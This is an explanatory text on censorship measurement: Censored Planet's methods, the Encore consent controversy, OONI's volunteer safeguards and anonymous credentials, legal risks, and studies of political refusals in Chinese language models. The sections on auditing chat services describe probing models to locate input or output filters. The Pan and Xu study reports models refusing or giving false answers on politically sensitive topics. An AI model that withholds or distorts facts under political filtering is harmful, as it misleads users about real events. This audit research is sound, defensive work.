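The researchers call the remaining billion "confirmed", but they use the word more loosely than OONI does. They count every reset and timeout as blocking if the control tests worked, whereas OONI would normally call such a result an anomaly. Blocking may also have a local cause. Roya Ensafi, who leads the project, gave the example of a site that appears 10 percent blocked in a country because one of ten vantage points is at a university with its own filter (University of Michigan, 2019).

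To reduce the influence of unusual networks, the researchers calculated a weighted average for each country. They chose each network's weight so that its results, multiplied by the weight, came as close as possible to the country's simple average over time. In Pakistan, the weighting removed two spikes caused by a few vantage points and kept a widespread increase in November 2018. But the formula gives more weight to networks that block less. Suppose a country has two networks with one vantage point each, and they steadily block 1 percent and 3 percent of sites. The simple average is 2 percent, but the weights are 2 and two-thirds, so the weighted average is 1.5 percent. In a country where each provider censors differently, this method may understate the blocking that customers of the strictest providers experience.

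The researchers then looked for sudden changes over time. Their software converted each series of weekly changes into a sequence of four symbols. For every date, it counted how often short combinations of symbols occurred just before and just after. The anomaly score was the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of counts, so a high score meant the pattern had changed.

Using this method, the researchers identified 15 major censorship events, ten of them previously unreported. Sri Lanka's blocking of social media after the Easter bombings of 21 April 2019 was already known, but Censored Planet found 22 blocked sites, while other groups had listed seven. It also recorded a new spike in blocking in the week of 12 May, although most reports said the ban had ended by 1 May.

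The count of 15 is not an independent test of the detector. The researchers had already picked ten key events from the data by hand and used them to compare detection methods. At one setting, their preferred method found seven of the ten while flagging 4.79 percent of the data points. A more sensitive setting found nine but flagged 11.67 percent, which would mean many more alerts to check. Only four of the 15 events came from the detector's own list of highest scores, and the researchers could not link any of the four to a known political event.

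An unreported event may be one that other projects missed, or it may be an error. OONI's data was often not enough to tell which. In Cameroon, for example, OONI had only 46 successful measurements from the month around one event. In Japan, during the G20 summit in June 2019, Satellite found DNS blocking in 47 of 51 networks, affecting sites such as the Washington Post. Censored Planet's researchers treat this as nationwide censorship, but only the timing connects it to the summit. ICLab had also recorded high rates of news site blocking in Japan, but suspected a false positive.

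Satellite's results in particular warrant some caution. Akhavan Niaki and colleagues examined its published data from 2018 and concluded that 83.8 percent of the DNS answers it classed as censored might be false positives. Censored Planet's later filtering should have removed many such errors, but a surprising result from a single technique still needs confirmation from inside the country.

Tsai, Sundara Raman and colleagues from the same laboratory later built another detector, described in *Modeling and Detecting Internet Censorship Events*. They used decision trees, which sort results by a series of simple rules, partly because the output of earlier time-series methods was hard to interpret.

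### Querying a model from the researcher's own account

Researchers who question a chat service from their own accounts share some of Censored Planet's advantages. They don't need local volunteers to type forbidden questions, and they can ask the same questions every week in the same language and product, which would make changes easier to detect.

The main weakness is also similar, in that a researcher abroad may not get the answers that residents get. A VPN changes only the apparent location. The account may still have a foreign phone number, and the provider may recognise the VPN and treat its users differently.

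ICLab could treat its results as a lower bound on censorship, because home connections tend to be censored more than data centres. Model auditors cannot assume the same, because a provider might filter more for residents of its home country, or might restrict a subject only for users in a foreign country whose government demands it. The researcher's account could therefore show either more or less filtering than a local user's account.

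Some of the remote techniques could help locate a filter. Following Quack, an auditor could ask a chat service to repeat a sentence that contains a sensitive name, then do the same with a harmless name. The auditor could then ask the service to read the sentence and reply only "received", much as a discard server accepts a message without returning it. An input filter is a likely cause if the service blocks the sensitive name in both tests, while an output filter is more likely if it blocks the name only in the first. The model's training could produce either pattern, so the auditor would also need to check whether the refusal is a fixed error message.

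Made-up names, which Hyperquack uses as controls, are less reliable for testing language models than for testing web servers. A web server that hosts neither site should respond the same way to a real domain name and an invented one. But a language model's training data may contain a great deal about a real dissident and nothing about an invented person, so its answers would differ even without filtering. The comparison works better for simple tasks, such as repeating a sentence, that should not require information about the person.

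Censored Planet's public notices would also carry more risk in a model audit, where they could help the provider identify the auditor's account. In 2020, the project's researchers had no reason to think any country was hiding censorship from them, although a few small networks had blocked their probes. Model auditors could announce the study and offer a contact address without identifying their accounts.

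A practical design would use the auditor's account for regular measurements and a few local accounts to check them, much as Censored Planet's researchers suggest using OONI data to confirm their findings locally. The local checks should follow a fixed schedule, because auditors who ran them only when results from their own account changed could miss a filter that applies only to local users.

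## Consent and protection for the people whose connections were used

Tests from home connections come closest to what residents experience, but researchers need somebody's connection to run them. In 2014, Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster, then both at Georgia Tech, launched Encore, which made the browsers of people visiting ordinary websites request other sites that a government might be blocking. The researchers did not ask the visitors for permission, and the project set off a dispute over when censorship researchers need consent.

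### How Encore used visitors' browsers

Web pages routinely load images, scripts and advertisements from other companies' servers. Browsers usually stop a page from reading what another site sends back, but they do let it find out whether an embedded image loaded. Burnett and Feamster (2015), in *Encore*, turned this into a censorship test:

1. A website owner adds one line of code to a page.
2. When someone opens the page, their browser downloads a small measurement program.
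3. The program makes the browser request an image from a site that may be blocked, such as the small icon that appears in a browser tab. The image stays hidden.
4. The program sends the researchers a report of whether the image loaded.

The visitor notices nothing. The result is only a yes or a no, so Encore cannot show how a censor blocked a site. Individual pages are harder to test than images, so Encore loaded the page in a hidden frame and then timed how long one of its images took to load. Browsers keep copies of images they have downloaded, and images without a saved copy usually took at least 50 milliseconds longer, so a quick load suggested that the page had arrived.

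Many requests fail because of bad connections. Burnett and Feamster assumed that browsers would succeed at least 70 percent of the time if nobody was blocking a site. They counted the site as filtered in a region if there was at most a 5 percent chance of seeing so few successes there under that assumption, and if other regions showed no such shortfall. With ten attempts, a region would need four or fewer successes to count as filtered.

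By January 2015, Encore had seven months of data, and at least 17 volunteers had installed it on their websites. Burnett and Feamster counted 141,626 measurements from 88,260 IP addresses in 170 countries, a much wider reach than OONI had at the time. At least 1,000 measurements came from China, and more than 100 each came from Iran, Egypt and Saudi Arabia.

Burnett and Feamster found that 16 percent of visitors to one professor's home page in February 2014 lived in countries with well-known filtering policies, including China, India and Pakistan. The visitors had no particular reason to expect a censorship test.

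### From 300 addresses to three websites

Encore began in March 2014 with a list of more than 300 addresses. In early April, the researchers limited the list to website icons because they had too little data for each address. On 5 May they cut it again, this time for ethical reasons, and from then on tested only Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Many ordinary pages already send requests to these sites through "like" buttons and embedded videos, so one more request would hardly stand out.

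According to the case study of Encore in the textbook *Bit by Bit*, the May change followed questions from Ben Zevenbergen, then a graduate student, who worried about visitors in countries where requesting a sensitive site could be dangerous. By then, visitors' browsers had been testing the longer lists for at least six weeks.

The change made Encore safer and much less informative. Its results confirmed that China, Iran and Pakistan blocked YouTube and that China and Iran blocked Twitter and Facebook, which was already well known. Testing a human rights group's website would have been more useful, but visitors would have had more trouble explaining why their browsers had requested it.

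The program committee of SIGCOMM, a leading conference on computer networking, accepted the paper in 2015 but printed a statement above it saying that the committee endorsed neither the technique nor the experiments. SIGCOMM had never attached such a statement to a paper before. The committee wanted future guidelines to rule out experiments that expose users to an appreciable risk of substantial harm without their informed consent.

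The committee also said it would have rejected the paper without review if the researchers had not consulted their universities' ethics boards. But the boards at Georgia Tech and Princeton, where Feamster had moved, had both declined to review Encore formally. They concluded that it did not meet the definition of human-subjects research because it did not collect or analyse personally identifiable information. Neither board assessed how much danger a visitor in Iran might face.

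The formal ethics review also came late. Georgia Tech's board had given an informal opinion before the launch, but its formal answer came in September 2014, after reviewers at another conference had raised doubts. *No Encore for Encore?* points out that a conference committee also reviews research too late to prevent harm to participants, because it sees the work only when it is complete.

### The dispute under the Menlo Report

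The Menlo Report (2012) is a set of ethical guidelines for research on computers and networks. It adapts the Belmont Report, a US government commission's 1979 guidelines for medical and behavioural research. Menlo keeps Belmont's principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice, and adds respect for law and public interest. Under Menlo, researchers should also consider people whom a study may harm even though they are not its subjects. That description fits Encore's visitors better than the ethics boards' definition did.

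Respect for persons means treating people as capable of making their own decisions, normally by explaining the research and asking for consent. Burnett and Feamster argue that asking for consent was impractical because it would have meant explaining to people briefly visiting a website, in many languages, how browsers request content from other sites. Far fewer people would have taken part, and researchers would again have depended on activists who put themselves in danger.

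They also argue that consent does not reduce anyone's risk and may increase it, because someone who never knew about a request can honestly deny having made it. *Ethical Concerns for Censorship Measurement* (Jones, Ensafi and colleagues, 2015) makes a similar point. According to Lantern's summary of the paper, asking people for consent signals intent and draws attention to them. Feamster co-wrote that paper, so it is not independent support.

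The SIGCOMM committee believed that most people for whom censorship is a real issue would probably have refused consent. If so, the practical difficulty of asking is a weak excuse for not asking, since the researchers would have been avoiding refusals they had reason to expect. Asking for consent can also reduce the total risk, even if it doesn't protect those who agree, because an activist already under surveillance can decline and leave participation to people with less to lose.

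How much deniability protects someone depends on who is judging them. Narayanan and Zevenbergen doubt that it would protect anyone in a country without fair trials. According to Lantern, which develops software for getting around censorship, Jones and colleagues also recognise that officials may be unable to tell a measurement from a deliberate visit, or may not care.

Encore had options between obtaining full consent and telling visitors nothing. Its own website had a notice and an opt-out link at the bottom of the page, but according to its instructions, other website owners probably had no duty to inform visitors. Narayanan and Zevenbergen suggest a more prominent notice, like the cookie banners on European websites, on every site that used Encore. But each IP address contributed only 1.6 measurements on average, so many visitors would have finished taking part before they found an opt-out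 link.

**Beneficence** requires researchers to identify likely harms and benefits, reduce the harms and plan for any that remain. US research rules define "minimal risk" as risk no greater than people encounter in daily life. Burnett and Feamster rely on a similar comparison. They argue that browsers already contact many third parties that users know nothing about, and that each participant will be safer as measurements like Encore's become more common.

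The comparison works for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, but not for a banned religious group's website, which an ordinary page has little reason to contact. The committee also thought that advertising requests reflect what a user intended, at least in theory, while Encore's did not. Narayanan and Zevenbergen accept that advertising networks ignore users' expectations too, but they don't think universities should lower their standards to match. Safety in numbers would do little for the first participants, who would have to take the risk before many others had joined.

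**Justice** concerns who carries the risks and who gets the benefits. Visitors in countries with heavy censorship carried nearly all of the risk from Encore. As Narayanan and Zevenbergen note, they might eventually benefit from better tools for getting around blocks. That benefit is distant and uncertain, while the researchers got their data straight away.

**Respect for law and public interest** covers transparency, accountability and compliance with the law, which varied between the countries where Encore ran. Burnett and Feamster were open with other researchers. They released the software, published the history of their test list and discussed the project with ethics experts at several institutions, but most of this was invisible to the people whose browsers they used.

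On these principles, the three-site version is defensible mainly because the risk was so low, although it still fell short on respect for persons. The version with more than 300 addresses is much harder to justify, because the danger to some visitors was unknown and they had no chance to refuse. Public opinion seems to have favored the critics. Burnett and Feamster cite a survey by Schechter in which most respondents considered unrestricted use of Encore highly unethical. They object, however, that the survey did not explain the ordinary risks of browsing, the benefits of the research or safer ways to run it.

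Censorship researchers have also applied the Menlo principles to remote measurement. *Augur* recognises that its technique can make a user appear to be contacting a censored site, and Censored Planet prefers infrastructure machines for the same reason. A model audit that secretly sent political questions through strangers' chatbot accounts would be harder to defend than Encore, since the service could link each question to a named customer.

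### What OONI's volunteers agree to

OONI's volunteers install the OONI Probe app themselves, so they at least know that they are taking part, but they also need to understand what could happen to them. OONI publishes a page of risks, which include fines, imprisonment, physical assault and being placed on a government watch list. OONI also warns that some countries may treat any active network measurement as illegal, or even as espionage. Anyone monitoring a volunteer's connection can see that the person is running OONI Probe.

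New users also take a short quiz on the risks during onboarding, which is sensible because people often accept long warnings without reading them.

Volunteers can adjust their exposure by choosing which tests to run and which websites to include, and they can stop the app from sending in their results. The website test may request pornography or hate speech, which can be illegal to access, while the WhatsApp test only contacts servers that more than a billion people already use. Another test deliberately sends malformed messages, which a network operator could mistake for an attack.

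OONI publishes the country, network and time of each test with its results. OONI (2024) explains in its data policy that volunteers cannot withhold the country or network from results they submit, because the data would be of little use without them. It tries not to collect IP addresses and removes those it finds, but some may remain in the published results, for example when a tested website includes the visitor's address in the page it sends back. However, the speed tests in the OONI Probe app run on servers belonging to another organisation, Measurement Lab, which publishes the volunteer's IP address regardless of their settings in the app.

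Leaving IP addresses out of OONI's public data offers volunteers limited protection against their internet provider. The provider knows which customer was using which address, and it could compare its own records with the times in the data. This might not be difficult on a network with only one volunteer. OONI lists this kind of identification as a risk.

OONI's approach leaves much of the responsibility with the volunteer. It strongly urges people to consult a local lawyer before they install the app, which few are likely to do, and its terms state that they run the software at their own risk. But stronger warnings have drawbacks. In January 2015, Arturo Filastò of OONI asked other researchers for help with the wording, and Nishihata (2015) replied in *Ethics of Censorship Measurement*. Some people had told Filastò that the draft could frighten users unnecessarily and might even endanger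 them, because they would have acknowledged that the tests could be illegal. This is close to Encore's argument about deniability, but OONI continued to warn people and looked for a clearer way to do it.

### ICLab's decisions about countries

ICLab needed far fewer volunteers because it mostly used commercial VPN servers. Nishihata, a research manager at the Citizen Lab, described the procedure for volunteers during the project's pilot phase. The universities involved required approval from an ethics board before any measurements. Volunteers received an explanation of the project's aims, the possible risks and their rights as participants, and only those who agreed to the consent document could run tests.

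The team also planned to rate the risk in each location as low, medium or high. It would start with Freedom House's scores for internet freedom and the Economist's democracy index, then add information about local conditions. ICLab would not allow tests in high-risk locations, which included places with armed conflict, such as Syria, and countries that were clearly too dangerous or impractical, such as North Korea or Cuba. Nishihata acknowledged that the indices were imperfect and that the team was still developing the scale.

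By 2019, Akhavan Niaki and colleagues considered Iran and Syria too risky for recruiting volunteers. They stayed in contact with their existing volunteers and followed political events in each country so they could respond if conditions became more dangerous, since consent given in a calm year does not cover the risks of a later crackdown.

ICLab's researchers preferred VPN servers partly for ethical reasons. A company that rents out servers should understand the risks of doing business in a country and is unlikely to put equipment where its staff could be punished for what customers do. ICLab avoided services that route traffic through home connections, which carry the same risks as volunteers' devices but are less transparent. Some operators of these services had reportedly spread their software like a virus. A researcher who rents such a connection may therefore be using the connection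 of someone who knows as little about the test as Encore's visitors did.

These protections limited ICLab's coverage. The researchers classed 32 of its countries as politically free, 22 as partly free and only eight as not free. OONI lets people in dangerous countries decide for themselves whether to take part, and it gets data from places where ICLab would not recruit. Neither policy is clearly better, but ICLab's makes more sense where researchers approach volunteers and can influence their decision, and OONI's where people seek out the software on their own.

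An ethics board decided that ICLab was not human-subjects research, because it did not collect personally identifiable information about volunteers. Akhavan Niaki and colleagues chose to follow the principles for human-subjects research anyway. Encore received the same classification as ICLab, although the two projects had very different approaches to consent.

### What the lack of known harm can show

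OONI knows of no user who has faced consequences for running OONI Probe, and it describes the risks as theoretical and quite speculative. Over more than ten years, the older OpenNet Initiative ran tests from users' computers in 77 countries and found that 42 of them filtered the internet. Its tests did not disguise requests for sensitive pages, but according to Lantern's summary of *Forgive Us our SYNs* (Crandall, Crete-Nishihata and Knockel, 2015), the authorities never arrested, pressured or intimidated any participant.

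This is evidence that punishment for measuring censorship is rare. Narayanan and Zevenbergen also quote Roger Dingledine, leader of the Tor Project, who saw little retaliation against people who only read forbidden material and don't write it. But there are several reasons not to treat the risk as zero.

OONI learns of harm to its volunteers only if someone reports it. It avoids collecting identities, which protects volunteers but prevents it from checking on them later. A volunteer questioned by the police may never learn that network tests led to the questioning, and someone on a watch list may not know it. Encore's researchers were even less likely to hear of harm, because visitors who did not know about the project had no reason to report anything to them.

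A small group of volunteers can escape harm even when testing is risky. If 200 people in a dangerous country run tests and none is harmed, the true risk could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Adding thousands of safe volunteers in Germany or Canada would improve the overall record but add no information about the risk in the dangerous country.

The volunteers also chose to take part, and people in the greatest danger may have decided against it. We can therefore learn little from OONI's record about what would happen to people whom researchers enrol without asking, and we can't use it to predict how a government will behave during a future war or wave of protests. In *Can censorship measurements be safe(r)?*, Jones and Feamster (2015) think it is almost certainly impossible to eliminate the risk, or even to determine whether one has succeeded. They proposed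 safer measurement techniques but had not used them on real networks. According to Lantern, this was because they thought the risks needed more consideration first.

### Proving a device's record without revealing its owner

OONI needs to protect its volunteers, but it also needs to know whether it can trust their data. The simplest way to recognise reliable devices would be to give each one a permanent number and publish it with every result. OONI explains that this would be dangerous because public results already include the network and time. Anyone could follow a device from home Wi-Fi to a mobile network during the commute and then to an office. Anyone who linked the number to a person would have a history of that person's movements.

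OONI's solution is an anonymous credential, a digital certificate that lets its holder prove certain facts without revealing their identity. The idea comes from the cryptographer David Chaum, who, as OONI's *Probe Security Without Identification* recounts, imagined people dealing anonymously with many organisations through one digital wallet. The version that OONI announced in early 2026 works like this:

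1. OONI's server issues a credential to the app. It contains a secret value unique to that installation, the installation's age and the number of measurements it has submitted. The app stores the credential, and the server keeps no copy.
2. To submit a result, the app combines its secret value with the identity of the current network to calculate a pseudonym. The pseudonym is the same every time the device uses that network and different on any other. Nobody can use the pseudonyms to link the two networks.
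3. The app creates a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Here it shows that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential and that the age and measurement count fall within certain ranges.
4. The server checks the proof. If it is valid, the server helps the app to create a new credential with the same secret value and age, and with one more measurement in the count. The server never learns the exact figures, and the app cannot raise the count by itself.

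If a phone has submitted 1,437 results, the proof might show only that the number is above 1,000. An exact count could be unique to that phone, which would let an observer recognise it on another network even though its pseudonym had changed. In 2025, OONI gave example ranges that start at more than one week for age and more than 1,000 for measurements. It intends to choose ranges that many devices share. Some identifying information could still leak, because a device's move from one range to the next could help to identify it, and the results still include details such as the app version.

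In its July 2026 report on faulty data, OONI assessed the credentials mainly by working through an imagined incident in which a few devices on one network suddenly send many results with the wrong time. Staff notice and introduce a rule that, for that network alone, accepts proofs only from older installations with at least 1,000 measurements. Apps that meet the rule can submit verified results, while others can still submit without a proof and have their results marked "unverified". If an app tries to use a more lenient rule meant for other networks, the check fails and OONI marks the result accordingly.

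The example shows how OONI could limit bad data without identifying anyone. But OONI accepts that it cannot target one device precisely, so the rule also affects honest newcomers on the same network. This could matter a great deal during a crisis, because new blocks tend to bring in new volunteers, who have no track record. Analysts who used only verified results might then discard some of the best evidence of a new block.

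A long record doesn't guarantee good data. With a credential, the unexplained program in China that ran 200 tests a minute could reach 1,000 measurements in five minutes. An installation's age is harder to fake, but a patient attacker could register many installations and wait. The credentials don't prevent this, so OONI plans to limit registrations separately.

There is no field evidence yet that the credentials reduce bad data. In its review of 2025, OONI reported that it had added the credential software to its servers and was still adding it to the app. Engineers at Apple, Google and Cloudflare had commented on the system, and the security company OpenZeppelin had audited it for free. By July 2026 OONI was rolling the system out to users. It still has to measure how many results arrive with valid proofs, which app versions cause errors and whether the checks slow down submissions.

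### Safeguards and the risks they address

| Safeguard | Risk |
|---|---|
| Ethics review before data collection, including of people who are not formal "subjects" | Researchers overlook a danger until participants have already faced it |
| Informed consent with a real chance to refuse | People with the most to lose take part unknowingly |
| Clear warnings and a quiz | Volunteers agree without understanding the risks |
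| A choice of tests and websites | The device requests illegal or conspicuous material |
| Country limits and continued contact | Testing is too dangerous in a country, or becomes so later |
| Removal of IP addresses and an option not to submit results | Someone uses public data to identify a volunteer |
| A different pseudonym on each network | Someone tracks a volunteer between home, work and other places |
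| Broad ranges for age and activity | An unusual record reveals which device sent a result |

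## How censorship researchers handled the law in different countries

A test can be illegal even if the volunteer consents to it. A single measurement can involve the laws of the volunteer's country, the tested website's country and the researchers' country. Most of the legal harm researchers have warned about remains hypothetical, but at least three governments have blocked the websites of measurement projects.

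### Who could face legal trouble

Volunteers face the widest range of risks because the requests come from their own devices. They risk accessing banned content, and OONI warns that some tests may also break computer-misuse laws or the internet provider's terms of service. Other tests check whether people can reach Tor and Psiphon, two tools for getting around censorship, and some countries may forbid such tools. Even where no law mentions measurement software, a government could use national security law against them if it decides the published data endangers the state.

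Volunteers may be publishing banned content as well as downloading it, because the app uploads the pages it receives. Dan O'Huiginn raised this possibility in *On the ethics of soliciting measurements and informed consent* (2014), a discussion on OONI's developer mailing list that ran into January 2015. He admitted that only a "bloody-minded lawyer" would make the argument.

Roya Ensafi, who later led Censored Planet, raised a more serious fear in the same discussion, writing as royaen (2014) that a government might see lending a machine to foreign researchers as spying. Sending network data to servers abroad or paying volunteers could add to the suspicion. At the time, Arturo Filastò of OONI was paying two volunteers a small monthly fee to keep a test device running at home. Collin Anderson objected that payment might lead people to accept risks they would otherwise refuse.

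The owner of a remote machine could also come under suspicion if officials thought it was deliberately contacting a banned site. Ensafi considered this unlikely with her technique, because the two machines never complete a connection or exchange any data. But officials would notice this only if they examined the packets closely. The Internet Measurement Conference had rejected her paper in 2014 on ethical grounds, and she was already working on using routers instead of people's computers.

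VPN providers risk losing their business in a country whether or not researchers use them. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Crackdown on Bypassing Online Censorship* (2026) describes increasing blocks on VPN services and the removal of VPNs from app stores. Venezuela's main internet providers blocked the websites of at least 21 VPN services on 9 January 2025, the day before the presidential inauguration. Both governments were trying to stop people from evading censorship, so these cases do not show that measurement adds to a provider's risk.

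The research team has to consider computer-misuse and data protection law. Its records can also put volunteers at risk. OONI tells people who write to it for advice that their correspondence is not legally privileged, so law enforcement could subpoena it.

### Governments that blocked measurement projects

China began blocking OONI's website and the servers that receive its results on 7 July 2023. Before then, OONI had collected more than 8 million measurements from 193 Chinese networks over nine years (OONI, 2023). OONI suspected that the block was connected to its recent report on the blocking of F-Droid, an app store, but the authorities gave no explanation. The number of measurements from China fell sharply and was still low two weeks later.

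OONI published instructions for sending results through Snowflake, a tool that helps people reach Tor, and warned that running its app in China might now attract more attention. The workaround let volunteers continue, but it required them to use a circumvention tool, which the authorities could also object to.

Russia gave a legal reason for blocking OONI Explorer, the website where OONI displays its data. On 4 September 2024 the country's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, decided to restrict one page of the site. It notified OONI by email on 11 September, and internet providers began blocking the site the same day. According to OONI (2024), the regulator cited Article 15.1 of Russia's 2006 information law and said the page contained prohibited information about getting around censorship. The page showed only measurements of whether three circumvention tools were reachable.

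Russian internet providers could not block just one page of OONI Explorer because the site uses HTTPS, so they blocked the whole site. They did not block OONI's main website or app, and the number of measurements from Russia stayed fairly stable. The Russian regulator apparently objected to what OONI published rather than to the testing.

In Venezuela, the monitoring group VE sin Filtro uses OONI Probe alongside other tests. Its *Censored Network* (2025) lists the group's own website among the blocked sites but gives no start date for the block. Internet providers, which need the telecommunications regulator's permission to operate, block sites on government orders. These orders generally involve no court and allow no appeal, so the group has no obvious way to challenge the block.

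None of these accounts describes a prosecution for running tests, but some legal trouble may have gone unreported, since outsiders can detect a blocked website much more easily than a police interview. Fear of punishment can also distort the data. Wendzel and colleagues point out that measurements may reflect only the experiences of people willing to take the risk.

### The legal analysis of Encore

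Encore tested websites through visitors' browsers without asking the visitors, so its researchers could not leave the legal question to volunteers. For US law, Narayanan and Zevenbergen relied on Jonathan Mayer, an expert on cybersecurity law. Mayer considered the scope of US computer-misuse law unsettled, but thought the courts had agreed that it is illegal to get around a security protection on someone else's system, and that access must stop once its owner explicitly withdraws permission.

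Narayanan and Zevenbergen found no breach of US law, because Encore used browser features as their designers intended and its main deployment let people opt out. They could not conclude that Encore was legal in every country where it ran.

One legal opinion could not have covered all of Encore's work. Its researchers worked in the United States but collected measurements from 170 countries, and it was unclear whose law applied. A full opinion would have had to examine each country's rules on censorship, privacy and data protection. At one week per country, this would have taken one lawyer more than three years, and some of the laws would have changed in the meantime.

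Some rules are also unwritten, or depend on how officials interpret them. Narayanan and Zevenbergen give the example of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Chinese officials might treat a request for its website as support for the movement, or treat the measurements as helping a foreign power map the national filter. A legal opinion on requests to YouTube would not address either risk, so researchers would need new advice whenever they changed the test list.

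Burnett and Feamster argued that laws against accessing filtered content may be impossible to enforce, because any website can make a visitor's browser request another site. Filastò made a similar point about OONI, saying that a censor would struggle to prove its case in a just court. But he accepted that some of the countries OONI measures lack just courts.

Narayanan and Zevenbergen say ethicists would advise against doing anything that could make people appear to have broken the law. They allow exceptions when a law is itself against the public interest, but only if the researchers accept responsibility for the consequences and have plans to limit the harm. Encore's researchers probably could not have met these conditions, because they did not know who the visitors were and could not have taken their place in court.

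### What an ethics board decides

US ethics boards follow a federal regulation called the Common Rule, which defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains identifiable private information, or data through intervention or interaction with that person. If a study involves human subjects, the board examines how the researchers will limit the risks to them; otherwise, it may have nothing more to review.

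Encore and ICLab fell outside the definition of human-subjects research, and Liang and colleagues obtained an official exemption for Pathfinder, their study of home connections. None of these decisions established whether the requests were legal in a participant's country.

OONI was not part of a university, so it did not need a board's approval. Filastò called this a slight advantage, while Joss Wright, another researcher in the field, found it "deeply worrying" because nobody independent would weigh the project's aims against the risks to other people. As O'Huiginn understood it, boards respond to specific research proposals, so a board could not have given OONI a general clearance anyway.

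Lawyers can help with some of what boards leave out, but Anderson doubted that they could do more than advise OONI on its own liability. He expected a lawyer to be of little help to volunteers in countries where working with a foreign organisation is itself a crime. O'Huiginn's draft warning left space for a link to a guide to relevant laws around the world. He assumed that a digital rights group such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation had written one, but nobody in the discussion supplied it.

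OONI's risk page now suggests questions for volunteers to ask a local lawyer, including whether the country bans measurement or circumvention software, whether internet providers must track what customers do online, and whether anyone has faced criminal charges over their internet activity. These are sensible questions, but a project could ask a lawyer in each country once and share the answers, rather than expecting every volunteer to pay for the same advice.

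### Practices that reduce legal risk

The surest protection is not to run tests where they could get someone arrested. Razaghpanah and colleagues noted in 2016 that the risk to volunteers in countries such as Syria had already ruled out testing there. ICLab limited where it recruited for the same reason. Anderson had proposed a similar limit for OONI's paid volunteers, starting with countries that did well in rankings such as Freedom House's.

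Researchers can sometimes avoid using local participants. *ProtoScan* looked for filters that act on traffic in both directions, which researchers can trigger from a country without censorship, so it needed no cooperation from anyone inside the censored network. Tang and colleagues used servers they rented for ethical reasons and accepted that they would find fewer blocked sites in some places.

Bhaskar and Pearce tested the same single blocked domain on every remote machine in a country. They chose the domain by hand, excluding subjects such as terrorism, and used only tests that would not cause the machine to contact the banned site. They also used as few machines in each network as they could.

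Pathfinder sent requests containing a banned site's name over participants' connections to its own servers, which returned a harmless page. The connections never carried the banned content, which should weaken any charge of accessing it. But a censor watching a connection could still read the name and suspect the participant of deliberately visiting the site.

OONI has begun to distinguish the risks of different versions of the same test. *New OONI Probe TLS Middlebox Experiment* (Nourin, 2026) describes a test that locates filtering equipment by sending requests that expire at different points along the route. The default mode records the country and network of each router on the way, which Nourin says adds no new risk. An advanced mode also records the routers' IP addresses and response times, which could reveal the volunteer's city and, in the worst case, their exact IP address.

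The advanced mode can locate censorship down to the city, which OONI's partners had long requested. People have to opt in, which protects them better than one general warning because those who never read about the risks get the safer mode. Only the command-line version of OONI Probe offers the advanced mode, and in November 2026 OONI was asking users for feedback before adding it to the main app.

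### Practices that move the risk to someone else

A warning reduces a volunteer's legal risk only if it leads them to skip a dangerous test. If they run the test anyway, the warning mainly helps the project. Under OONI's terms, neither OONI nor the Tor Project is liable for harm to users, so a volunteer who gets into trouble cannot expect compensation from either.

Similarly, a proxy provider's permission could protect researchers from a contract dispute but could not change what local law allowed the people sharing their connections to do. Liang and colleagues rented home connections from Proxyrack, which pays people to share them. The company confirmed that the experiments complied with its terms of service and that participants knew about this kind of use, and the researchers used each connection no more than once a week. But 1,256 of the connections were in China and 2,003 were in Russia,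 both among the countries with the most censorship in the results.

Using commercial VPN servers moves the risk from volunteers to a company. This is usually better, because a company can take legal advice and decide where to operate, while a volunteer may face the consequences at home. But a provider that has accepted the risks of ordinary customers has not necessarily agreed to let researchers systematically request banned websites.

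Local partners can reduce the risks of a study, but they can also bear some of those risks themselves. Akhavan Niaki and colleagues placed most of ICLab's volunteer devices through non-governmental groups and other organisations interested in censorship policy. Such partners may notice a change in the political situation before a foreign university does. They are also easier for the government to find, so they need to help decide which tests to run and when to stop.

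Public notices and opt-outs mainly help with objections from people who run networks and servers. Censored Planet offered both and received few complaints. Liang and colleagues described their study and gave contact details on the page their servers returned, and received no complaints during the experiment. But the people whose home connections they used probably never saw that page, because the proxy software would simply have passed it on. The lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that no participant got into trouble.

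## Sets of political questions sent to language models

Researchers usually study political filtering by using their own accounts to send one fixed list of questions to several models, then comparing the answers.

### 145 questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked nine models 145 questions from three sources:

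- events that the Chinese government had censored on social media, which earlier research had identified
- events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022
- Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China had blocked one by one, before it blocked the whole Chinese edition in 2015

Thirty of the questions cover "less-sensitive" topics, on which the government allows some public discussion or publicises its own account. Pan and Xu chose these by judgement, then checked that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information about them.

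The four Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Ernie Bot from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025. The others were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The researchers used APIs and asked each question in 100 separate conversations, in random order. For most models, that makes 14,500 answers in each language.

When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No foreign model refused more than 2.8 percent of the questions. The Chinese models also generally gave shorter answers, with BaiChuan averaging 172 characters. Because refusals are short, Pan and Xu repeated the comparison without them. The Chinese models' answers were still shorter on average.

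The results for accuracy are less clear. Pan and Xu called an answer "completely inaccurate" if it lacked the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek's rate of completely inaccurate answers was about 22 percent, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the foreign models. But BaiChuan's rate was 8.3 percent, within the foreign range, perhaps because it refused many of the questions it might have got wrong. The automated accuracy check also agreed with human judges only 83 percent of the time, so small differences mean little.

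### Rival explanations for the gap

Chinese models may refuse more than foreign models because they learn from Chinese text, which decades of censorship have shaped. If so, they should refuse much more in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu found that models did refuse more in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. They concluded that training data could not fully explain why Chinese models refuse more.

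This test can miss filtering because China's rules tell providers to filter all their training data, so a company may have removed the same subjects in both languages. Foreign models are also an imperfect control. Osmonbekov (2026) reports on a study in *Nature* which found that Chinese state media gets into training data and can influence answers about China. GPT-4o and Claude Opus, both American, gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English.

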